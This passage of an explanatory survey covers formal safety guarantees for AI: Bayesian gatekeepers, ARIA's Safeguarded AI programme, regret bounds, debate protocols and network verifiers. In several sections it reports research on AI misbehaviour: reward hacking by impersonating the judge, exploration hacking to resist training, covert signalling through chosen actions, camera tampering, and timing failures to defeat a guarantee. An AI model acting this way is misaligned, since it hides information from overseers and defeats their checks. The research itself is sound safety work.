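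Dalrymple and colleagues make a weaker claim. They accept bounds on probability as well as outright proofs, and they see their framework as one of several methods to be used together, including testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks).

### When nobody knows which model is right

The grid's designers relied on one world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a gatekeeper with many candidate theories. The gatekeeper assigns each theory a prior probability, then uses Bayes' rule to update these to posterior probabilities as it receives data.

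In the cleaning robot example, suppose there are three theories about how often fast cleaning breaks the vase. The true rate is 10%, and the robot has cleaned fast ten times without an accident.

| Theory: chance of breaking the vase | Prior | Posterior after ten cleans without a breakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.838 |
| 10% (true) | 0.3 | 0.162 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.0002 |

Weighting each theory's risk estimate by the theory's posterior gives an average risk of 2.5%. The owner's limit is 1 in 11, or about 9%, so a gatekeeper that used the average would wrongly allow fast cleaning.

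Bengio and colleagues' gatekeeper uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. With an α of 0.01, it keeps the first two theories here and drops the third. The highest risk of fast cleaning under the remaining theories is 10%, so the gatekeeper forbids it.

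The theorem is that if

α < δ × (the prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk among the theories the gatekeeper keeps, however long it goes on collecting data. In the example, a δ of 0.05 requires an α below 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, so an α of 0.01 gives at least 95% confidence.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. Because the true theory generates the data, this reciprocal never rises on average as data arrive. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So with probability at least 95%, the true theory's posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior, which is 0.015 here, and the gatekeeper never drops it.

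The data don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's own actions affect what it observes. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also prove a result for a simpler method, in which the gatekeeper uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted risk. After enough data, the risk that theory predicts is at least as high as the true risk. The guarantee is asymptotic and doesn't specify how much data is enough.

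Both results guarantee nothing unless the true theory is among the candidates and has some prior weight. A very small weight is nearly as bad as none. If the theories are computer programs and the prior halves with each extra bit of length, a true theory 1,000 bits long has a prior of about 10^−301, and α has to be smaller still. The gatekeeper would keep almost every theory that the data had not practically excluded, and some of those would predict disaster from harmless actions.

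Bengio and colleagues saw this kind of overcaution in a small simulation. An agent chose between ten slot machines for up to 25 turns, and an explosion ended the game if a payout was too high. There were 1,024 equally probable theories about the payouts, so 95% confidence would require an α below 0.00005. With α close to 0, the gatekeeper rejected almost every action, and the agent seldom set off an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, the agent often set off an explosion. In between, the method did about as well as averaging the theories.

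The simulation also showed that the limit on risk per action has to be low. When the limit was 10%, the agent often died even if the gatekeeper had access to the true theory. Twenty-five actions that each have a 10% risk carry a 93% chance of an explosion.

The bound can help against an agent that tampers with the camera. If α is small enough, the gatekeeper keeps both the theory about actual breakages and the theory about recorded ones as long as nobody has interfered with the recording. It can then block a first attempt at tampering if the theory about actual breakages counts tampering as harmful.

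Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including how to limit overcaution, calculate posteriors for realistic sets of theories, and turn harm described in ordinary language into an event that can be assigned a probability. They also plan to estimate the bound with a neural network, and the agent might learn to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe. Four of the seven authors now list an affiliation with LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal that Bengio founded in 2025.

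### Biology, people and harm

Andrew Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds have argued that nobody can model the most serious threats well enough to prove anything useful about them. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

Dickson's general complaint was that a proof is about a model, which differs from the world. The engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander verified that its software would run as designed, but this did not guarantee that it would land. Ammann replies that a model can be inexact and still sound. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct if the temperature is 20, and that bound may be all a safety proof needs. The range for d in the grid example works the same way. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality,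 and would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

DNA synthesis shows that the difficulty of proving safety depends heavily on which property people want to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that an AI for biochemical design should produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Dickson objected that predicting the harm from a new virus would take a molecular simulation of an entire body. Hatfield-Dodds compared the proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

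Ammann argues that ruling out infection is easier than predicting an illness. Her test would check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus could not infect people. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the full scheme is too hard for now. The test is also narrower than Dalrymple and colleagues' specification for DNA synthesis, which includes toxic chemicals, because a sequence that codes for a toxin can be dangerous without helping a virus enter a cell.

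In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro described a more modest aim. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. Such a proof looks feasible, at least for the machine's software. But the board would then make the biological judgement, and the proof would not correct the board's mistakes.

People are harder to model than viruses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible human behaviours and proving that the specification holds for each. This suits the grid, where customers' decisions matter only through their combined effect on d, but not a chatbot, because the possible responses to a persuasive message include doing whatever it urges. Ammann agrees that chatbots are a poor fit, as are other problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

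Even a grid controller might influence people by hiding messages in its proposals. Ammann's remedy is to require a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that solution or decline. The gatekeeper in the grid example doesn't require this proof. If 16 corrections are admissible each second, the AI can send four bits a second to anyone who sees which one it chooses. Admitting only the cheapest safe correction would close this channel, but someone would then have to prove which correction was cheapest.

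Dickson also doubted that anyone could collect enough data about the present state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. Ammann again answers that bounds are enough. If the grid's sensors can be off by 0.02 Hz when measuring y, the gatekeeper can require the measured value of y + u to be within 0.08 Hz of zero instead of 0.10 Hz. The proof still holds, though the AI has slightly fewer actions available. This is a good answer for quantities that engineers can measure. But for the virus test, the initial data would include a complete list of the proteins on human cells, and one omission could invalidate the proof.

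Harm is still difficult to specify. Ammann would list the conditions a particular system must stay out of, rather than define harm in general, and would treat the system's performance separately. It may even be enough to prove that a backup controller can still recover, as the grid's gatekeeper does. AI tools could search for unwelcome cases that a draft specification allows, and outsiders could inspect and dispute the text. This makes the task more manageable, but somebody still has to think of the right conditions. If the grid's AI could also disconnect customers, the limit on frequency would not stop it from cutting off a hospital.

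In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates describe closed, well-understood settings when arguing that the approach is feasible, and the dangers of advanced AI when arguing that it is important. The complaint is fair for some of the advocacy, though Ammann does say where she thinks the approach fails. Hatfield-Dodds also called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter replied that the framework was less than a year old and that several funded projects would test it.

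### ARIA's programme

The largest of those tests is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, the framework's lead author, ran it first, and Ammann has since taken over.

The original plan had three strands. The first would develop tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. In the second, a nonprofit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning needed to use those tools. The third would try out gatekeepers in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA hoped that success would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

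In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand and moved its £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon exist anyway. He also said he would probably not have chosen any of the teams that applied.

ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, though projects from the first phase continue. The demonstrations were meant to offer a safer alternative to general chat access, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA dropped the phase because it now considers that hypothesis false. In May 2026 Ammann added that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme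 would instead focus on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

None of these reasons is a technical failure of a gatekeeper. ARIA changed course before the planned second phase could test gatekeepers in physical settings, so it is still unknown whether they would have worked there. ARIA has mostly funded preparatory work. Its *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded projects on theory. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun working with companies on applications. This work is a start on a world model but does not yet provide a guarantee.

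The change does count against the plan for making AI in general safe. A gatekeeper protects people only from an AI whose actions have to pass through it. If anyone can use a dangerous model directly, a certified grid controller won't stop them from using that model to attack the grid.

Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs but come too late to help with models and specifications. Dalrymple's reason for cancelling the machine-learning strand fits the first part of that prediction. The second part is still open, and it matters more for biology and power grids than for software.

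### Verified software

Software suits formal verification because a program already has a precise meaning, so the world model can consist mostly of definitions of the programming language and the processor. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, notes that attackers look for inputs that make code do something its designers didn't intend. If developers prove that no such input exists, these attacks can't succeed. Ordinary patching removes only one flaw at a time, and AI is making flaws much easier to discover.

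There is good evidence that safety can be proved relative to a mathematical model of the world. Between 2012 and 2017, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA built formally verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter. Expert attackers could not break it. The obstacle has been the amount of work required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year per 340 lines.

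AI has begun to reduce the work of proving code correct. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, general-purpose language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. A proof checker has to accept each proof, so developers can use the code without trusting the model that wrote it.

ARIA plans to fund three to six teams to build verified components in eight-week cycles. In each cycle, the teams will spend six weeks building and verifying components, an independent team will spend a week attacking the result, and everyone will spend the last week reviewing the work. Dalrymple's favourite candidate is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. As of mid-November 2026, ARIA had not named the successful teams on its *Safeguarded AI* page.

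Verified software could make AI safer by making it harder for an AI to break out of the computer it runs on, for thieves to steal a model, and for people to use AI to attack infrastructure. Hatfield-Dodds supports such work but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the AI systems themselves. For example, an AI with legitimate access to a bank account could misuse the account even if the software had no flaws.

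ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from the kind that verified code could stop. The rest comes from attacks such as tricking employees or tampering with suppliers. ARIA has an independent team attack the verified components, partly because a specification may be incomplete or rest on assumptions that fail in use.

An example in Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) shows how easily a specification can leave something out. The organisation that develops Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib. It proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. This rules out any loss of data, but a program that left every file unchanged, compressing nothing, would satisfy the same theorem. The theorem also covers only files that the library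 itself has compressed, so it doesn't cover a corrupted file sent by an attacker.

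## Can theorems about training and oversight guarantee what a learned system does?

Engineers verifying a compression library can read its code and decide what to prove about it, but a neural network's behaviour comes out of a training process that its developers choose. Some theorists therefore try to prove things about training, such as that a learner with enough experience does nearly as well as possible, or that a training game rewards honest answers more than dishonest ones. These are asymptotic guarantees, and the alignment team at UK AISI has built its research agenda around them.

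### What a regret bound allows

The usual guarantee in reinforcement learning is a regret bound. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 on each step, and a learner's total regret after T steps is provably at most √T. After 10,000 steps the total is at most 100, so the average regret is at most 0.01 per step. After a million steps the average is at most 0.001.

The bound limits the total loss, not how the losses are spread. Over 10,000 steps, a total of 100 could be a loss of 0.01 on every step, or a loss of 1 on a hundred steps and nothing on the rest. If a broken vase counts as a loss of 1, the cleaning robot could break a hundred vases and still satisfy the bound. That is tolerable if someone keeps replacing the vases, but a low average loss gives little assurance of safety when a single mistake can be fatal.

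Proofs of regret bounds usually assume that such mistakes cannot happen, because a learner often has to try an action to find out what it does. Vanessa Kosoy explains the difficulty in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). For example, a robot might have to choose between two doors and be unable to leave the room it enters. In one possible world, it earns 1 on every step in the left room and nothing in the right room. In another, the rooms are swapped. If the robot goes left with probability p, its expected regret after T steps is (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These add up to T, so in at least one world its expected regret is at least T/2, which is 5,000 after 10,000 steps. No learning algorithm can guarantee less, because the robot can't learn which room is better until it has entered one.

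Kosoy calls irreversible steps like these "traps". Learning can be slow even without them. For example, suppose a terminal rewards the robot only for entering the correct 20-bit password, and otherwise lets it try again. There are no traps, and the robot has only 20 bits to learn, but it will need about half a million attempts on average.

### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of agents, and starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which no computer can run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, updates on its observations by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility.

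An agent that runs on a real computer can only consider hypotheses simple enough to plan with. The true world is almost certainly not among them, since it contains the agent's own hardware and much more. Other agents cause a problem even in principle. If Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, neither simulation ever finishes. Learning theorists have good results for simple prediction tasks where the true hypothesis is missing, but far fewer for agents that act.

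Kosoy's answer is called infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is one probability distribution over what will happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of distributions ("convex" means that the set also contains every mixture of its members). The agent picks the policy π whose worst case is best:

maximise over π: the minimum, over all P in the set, of E_P[U | π].

In the cleaning robot example, with the owner's utilities, cleaning carefully first and then fast is worth 10 − 55b, where b is the probability that fast cleaning breaks the vase. Cleaning carefully on both turns is worth 7.5. If the robot's hypothesis is only that b lies between 1% and 3%, careful-then-fast is worth 8.35 in the worst case, so the robot chooses it. If the hypothesis allows anything from 1% to 20%, the worst case is −1, so the robot cleans carefully on both turns.

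The true breakage rate might depend on the humidity, the owner's cat and many other things that the robot can't model. As long as the rate stays between 1% and 3%, the robot still gets at least 8.35 on average. The guarantee therefore only requires a partial description of the world to be true, which is much more plausible than the robot's list containing the exact truth. Bengio and colleagues' gatekeeper was also designed for the worst plausible theory, but its guarantee required the true theory to be a candidate.

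A learner can start with several such sets and learn from experience which one fits. Its regret is measured against the best worst-case value for that set. Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for such learners in 2025, but did not show that they can be run efficiently. Traps remain a problem, because if the set includes both two-door worlds, the robot can do no better than toss a coin.

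These results apply to human values only if somebody supplies the right utility function, and Kosoy lists two gaps. First, AIXI's utility depends on what it observes, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. Replacing the utility of the world with its expected value given the observations averages over possible worlds, but a regret bound is supposed to hold in the actual one. Second, the theory needs a way to recognise which systems are agents and what they want, without assuming that they are ideally rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and reward functions is an obstacle to this. Kosoy thinks it can be overcome, and has sketched a protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, that is meant to learn a user's values and act on them.

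In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that it would do so in time, and said that most of the work was still to come. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems, calls for guarantees about agents that could run on the hardware used for the largest models. For now the theory mainly clarifies what a guarantee for a learning agent would have to assume.

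### Debate as a proof system

Another group of theorists mostly accepts today's training methods and tries to improve the reward. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by debate. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Debate is meant to address scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding correct answers to questions that judges could not settle alone.

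The theory comes from the study of computational complexity. Suppose Alice claims that a program outputs "yes" after about a million steps, and the judge has time to check only one step. Alice writes down the contents of the computer's memory halfway through. If her claim is false, one half must contain an error, so Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. Alice then writes down the memory contents at the middle of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, one step is left, and the judge checks it.

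Each extra round doubles the length of the computation the judge can settle. Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with a modest amount of time (polynomial in the length of the question) can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe there are many more of them than such a judge could decide alone or verify from a written proof.

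*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that inspecting very few bits of the transcript can be enough for a judge, even on complex tasks. But perfect play is a strong assumption, because Bob has to know which half contains the error, and the 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described how, when the debaters' power is limited, a dishonest debater can offer an argument that both sides know is flawed, though neither can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such an "obfuscated argument" with prime numbers.

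Say x has 600 digits and is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. Alice divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to pick one range to dispute, and he can only guess. Alice then divides that range into ten more, and they repeat the process. After some 300 rounds, Bob's chance of having reached the factor is about 1 in 10^300. The judge divides x by the one number left, sees a remainder, and awards the debate to Alice.

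The first remedy was "doubly efficient" debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2024. Alice must write out her whole argument in a form that people could judge, and Bob then points to a flaw. An honest debater with realistic computing power can always win, because any error must appear in the text Alice has written. In the example, she would have to write out more divisions than there are atoms in the universe. But an honest programmer would also have to document every line of a large program in enough detail to answer any possible criticism, which gives up much of what made debate attractive.

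### Estimating where the flaw is

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, keeps the step-by-step division, but Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a subclaim for the next round and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Her reward is larger the further off it is in that direction. Bob's probability is checked against later estimates, except in the last round, when it is checked against human judgement.

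For the 600-digit number, Bob first puts the probability that x is prime near zero, then gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. If Alice picks a range and objects that 10% is too pessimistic, she is probably right, but only by 10 percentage points, and by one point in the next round. She earns almost nothing for her false claim, and Bob wins when neither side can find the flaw.

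Bob could also defeat sound arguments this way, by casting a little doubt on everything. The theorem therefore requires an honest Alice to have a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 90 published studies support it, and 60 do. At least 15 of those 60 must be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If we choose 15 at random to be wrong, each of the 60 is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 4. If 50 out of 99 studies support the drug, one mistake is enough and ρ is 50. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handing mathematical claims to a proof checker and reserving debate for questions that rest on plenty of imperfect evidence.

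Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average even if her argument is unstable, so instability doesn't reduce safety. It does reduce usefulness, because correct answers that have only unstable arguments are rejected.

The main result about training is that Alice's answer is right with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium where she commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. But the conditions are severe. For 95% accuracy, ε is 0.01. With a ρ of 4 and a debate of depth five, Alice must have a stable argument on all but ε/ρ⁶ of the questions, which is about 1 in 400,000, and must be able to answer her own subclaims equally reliably. The players must also be within about 0.0000024 of their best possible payoffs, on a scale from −1 to 1.

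The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It constructs his strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. It shows that a good strategy exists and bounds its size relative to Alice's, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

In the first version of the paper, this theorem had an error because the definition of stability used the wrong probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it. A formal guarantee can fail because of an error in its proof as well as a false bridging assumption, which is one reason to check such proofs by machine.

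In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen give a simpler protocol. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random with suitable probabilities. If Alice claims that 60 of the 90 studies support the drug when at most 45 do, at least 15 of her 60 claims are false, so Bob picks a false one at least a quarter of the time. At depth five, he reaches a false claim that the judge can check in at least one of every 4⁵ = 1,024 debates on average. Searching the full tree would mean examining 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion, subclaims.

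This protocol covers the same stable problems, but the guarantee now holds for each question separately, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. To cover arguments that aren't stable, theorists will have to assume more about how people judge.

### From a theorem to a safety case

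A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at UK AISI, 2025) outlines one that relies mainly on debate theorems. It considers a hypothetical, slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The AI works in a data centre with no outside connection. It gets a question, runs for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the data centre.

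The argument needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the AI close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the AI gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. That fraction stays small in use, because debate training continues.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The debate theorem supports the second claim but can't establish it alone, because it assumes good judges. Almost everything else in the argument is a bridging assumption. Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument was not strong with 2025 techniques.

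Engineers outside AI might object to the format itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases try to justify a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Buhl and colleagues use their sketch partly as a list of things to work on, but they start from a training method rather than a survey of hazards.

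### Does training reach the equilibrium?

The sketch offered only weak evidence for this. Algorithms can efficiently find equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but a game between language models is too large for that. Resolution, an organisation that two of the sketch's authors later helped found, accepts that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its equilibria, even if those equilibria are safe.

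The most encouraging experiment is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. In debate, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the judge's confidence in the solution fell. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

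Accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the baseline and 74.7% with debate, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small. The more important difference came after the peak, when the baseline model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but the debate model's accuracy held up. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline model's solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic.

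To check whether training had settled, Kenton and colleagues matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. After about 40% of training, neither side was clearly improving, and the players weren't cycling through the same strategies. Players at an equilibrium would produce this result, but so would players that were both stuck. There is some reason to suspect the critic was stuck. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when trained separately on that task, but learned slowly when trained to persuade the judge of the truth.

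Without a word limit, the critic also learned to win by writing longer and longer critiques. It won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. Their debates had no recursive subclaims, so the theorems above don't cover them.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on prover-estimator debate using questions about long passages of text. They report that the players learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play, and they attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. The evidence for that explanation is thin because they used a one-billion-parameter model that sometimes failed to state a valid probability, and they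 trained the estimator on labels from a stronger AI instead of having it play the game for reward.

It is also unclear how much the critic's own training matters. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On 28 coding, puzzle and proof questions, adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting better critiques produced no clear further gain. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic helped little or not at all. The two results may be compatible, because picking the best of ten or twenty solutions tests a critic much less severely than a long training run, in which the other player has time to learn how to get past it.

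### Could a model steer its own training?

Even a well-designed game can't reward a strategy that a player never tries. A model could therefore keep some behaviour by avoiding the alternatives during training, a failure known as exploration hacking. For example, a critic might never make a certain good objection, so training would never reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One of their suggestions is to hold one player, Alice, fixed and train the other, Bob, further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that Alice was not exploration hacking. They admitted that they didn't know how to get a robust guarantee and called this a major gap.

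This worry now has experimental support. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform and found that they could resist reinforcement learning on the targeted skills. In a weaker test, Kenton and colleagues prompted Alice to give wrong answers, and training soon overrode the prompt. They note that an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the model has reason to protect.

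### How good are the judges?

Debate theorems treat the judge's answers about the simplest subclaims as true. Human judges make mistakes, and how much those mistakes matter depends on whether they are independent. If 101 judges vote between two answers, each is right 57.6% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If the same misleading argument fools all of them, adding more judges doesn't help.

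The figure of 57.6% is from an experiment. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited 507 people across five experiments, arranging for about half to start out with a mistaken view of the topic, and also tested language models as judges. These are some of the results:

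| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, a single AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, and a single adviser did not. But the questions had two possible answers, so people still did only somewhat better than chance after a debate. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, with a rise from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test does not support that.

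The results for language models matter because the sketch uses an AI to simulate people's judgement instead of having people judge every debate. It therefore needs people to judge correctly and the AI to simulate their judgement accurately. Most of the language models that Carro and colleagues tested gained little from debate, and some did worse. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers. The same paper cites earlier work in which all the oversight methods tested succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

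Buhl and colleagues point to an error that good judges could also miss. Alice might use the same word in different senses in different subclaims. Each subclaim could then be true and the conclusion false, and a judge who sees only one subclaim couldn't notice. An older form of debate with cross-examination penalizes such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not.

Honesty also doesn't exclude every kind of harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who are honest and follow the rules can still disclose information in the transcript that they shouldn't. Buhl and colleagues themselves list the step from honest answers to safe actions as an open problem.

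### When are errors affordable?

The last two claims bring back regret bounds. Let L be the most that a single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions between one training update and the next. If the training objective were perfect, total regret after T decisions would be at most on the order of Lk√T. Debate isn't perfect, so Buhl and colleagues add a term for its error rate ε:

regret is at most on the order of Lk√T + LεT.

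Suppose L is 1, k is 10 and ε is 1%. Leaving out constant factors, both terms come to 10,000 after a million decisions. From then on the second term is larger, and the bound on the average loss never falls below 0.01, however long training continues. This is acceptable only if L is small. In what Buhl and colleagues call a high-stakes setting, where one decision can do great damage, the bound is no use and retraining after the mistake comes too late.

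They try to keep L small by sealing and resetting the data centre, and by having a separately trained checker debate each finished paper several times. They also argue that serious sabotage would take several bad actions. Suppose it takes five in a run of 1,000 actions, and the error rate is 1 in 1,000. If errors occur at random, the chance of five or more in a run is about 0.4%. Experts would have to estimate how many actions sabotage takes through threat modelling, in which they try to think of everything the AI might do. That number could fall as training makes the AI more capable.

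UK AISI criticises its own agenda, however, on the grounds that errors may not fall at random. Learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as scattered over the data, but a sufficiently advanced model could choose where to fail. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 allows 200 bad actions in 200 runs totalling 200,000 actions. A model could take all 200 in a single run, behave perfectly in the other 199, and still meet the guarantee. Resetting the data centre makes this harder to coordinate, but copies of the same model might arrive at the same plan without communicating.

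When UK AISI published the agenda in May 2025, it said it was far from being able to build a safety case on asymptotic guarantees. Exploration hacking was one reason. Another was that it didn't expect debate to converge to honesty until someone solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. Li and colleagues have since largely solved this for stable problems. But nobody can prove how many of the questions an AI researcher has to answer are stable, and UK AISI expects that most real chains of reasoning contain at least one step where a single mistake ruins the conclusion.

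## Can proofs or calculated estimates reach inside a trained neural network?

A debate theorem may limit how often a trained model gives wrong answers, but it doesn't identify the inputs on which a particular network will fail. Those inputs depend on the network's weights, so anyone who has the weights could in principle calculate what the network will do on untested inputs. Researchers have attempted this with both proofs and estimates.

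### Bounding what a network can output

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a network's output meets a given condition for every input in a given region. The simplest method is to work out the range of values each neuron can take, one layer at a time.

Suppose a network has one input x, between 0 and 1, and two neurons that compute

h₁ = max(0, x + 1) and h₂ = max(0, x).

Its output is y = h₁ − h₂, and we want to prove that y is always at least 0.5. The first neuron lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2. The lower bound of 0 is too loose to prove the condition, even though y always equals (x + 1) − x = 1. It is loose because it combines the lowest value of h₁, which needs x = 0, with the highest value of h₂, which needs x = 1.

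One remedy is to split the region. For x between 0 and 0.5, h₁ lies between 1 and 1.5 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y is at least 0.5. The other half gives the same bound, which completes the proof. But halving the range of each of 1,000 inputs would produce about 10^301 pieces. Better verifiers also track how each neuron depends on the input, and split only where necessary. In this example, tracking the formulas for h₁ and h₂ gives y = 1 directly. This tracking is harder when a neuron is zero for some inputs in the region and positive for others, because its formula changes between them.

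Neural network verifiers compete annually, and in 2025 eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A standard test problem is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 parameters. A typical property to verify is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

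Verifiers can also handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually to prove that tiny changes to one picture do not alter its label. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 75 million times the size of an ACAS Xu network. Faster verifiers would narrow that gap but would still need a region of inputs and a condition to check. "All situations in which the model might deceive someone" is not as easy to write down as "all pictures within a small distance of this one."

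### Does understanding a network shorten the proof?

These verifiers don't require an explanation of how a network solves its task. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues studied whether such an explanation would help. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of a few numbers. They then wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each giving a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and compared the proofs' lengths with their bounds.

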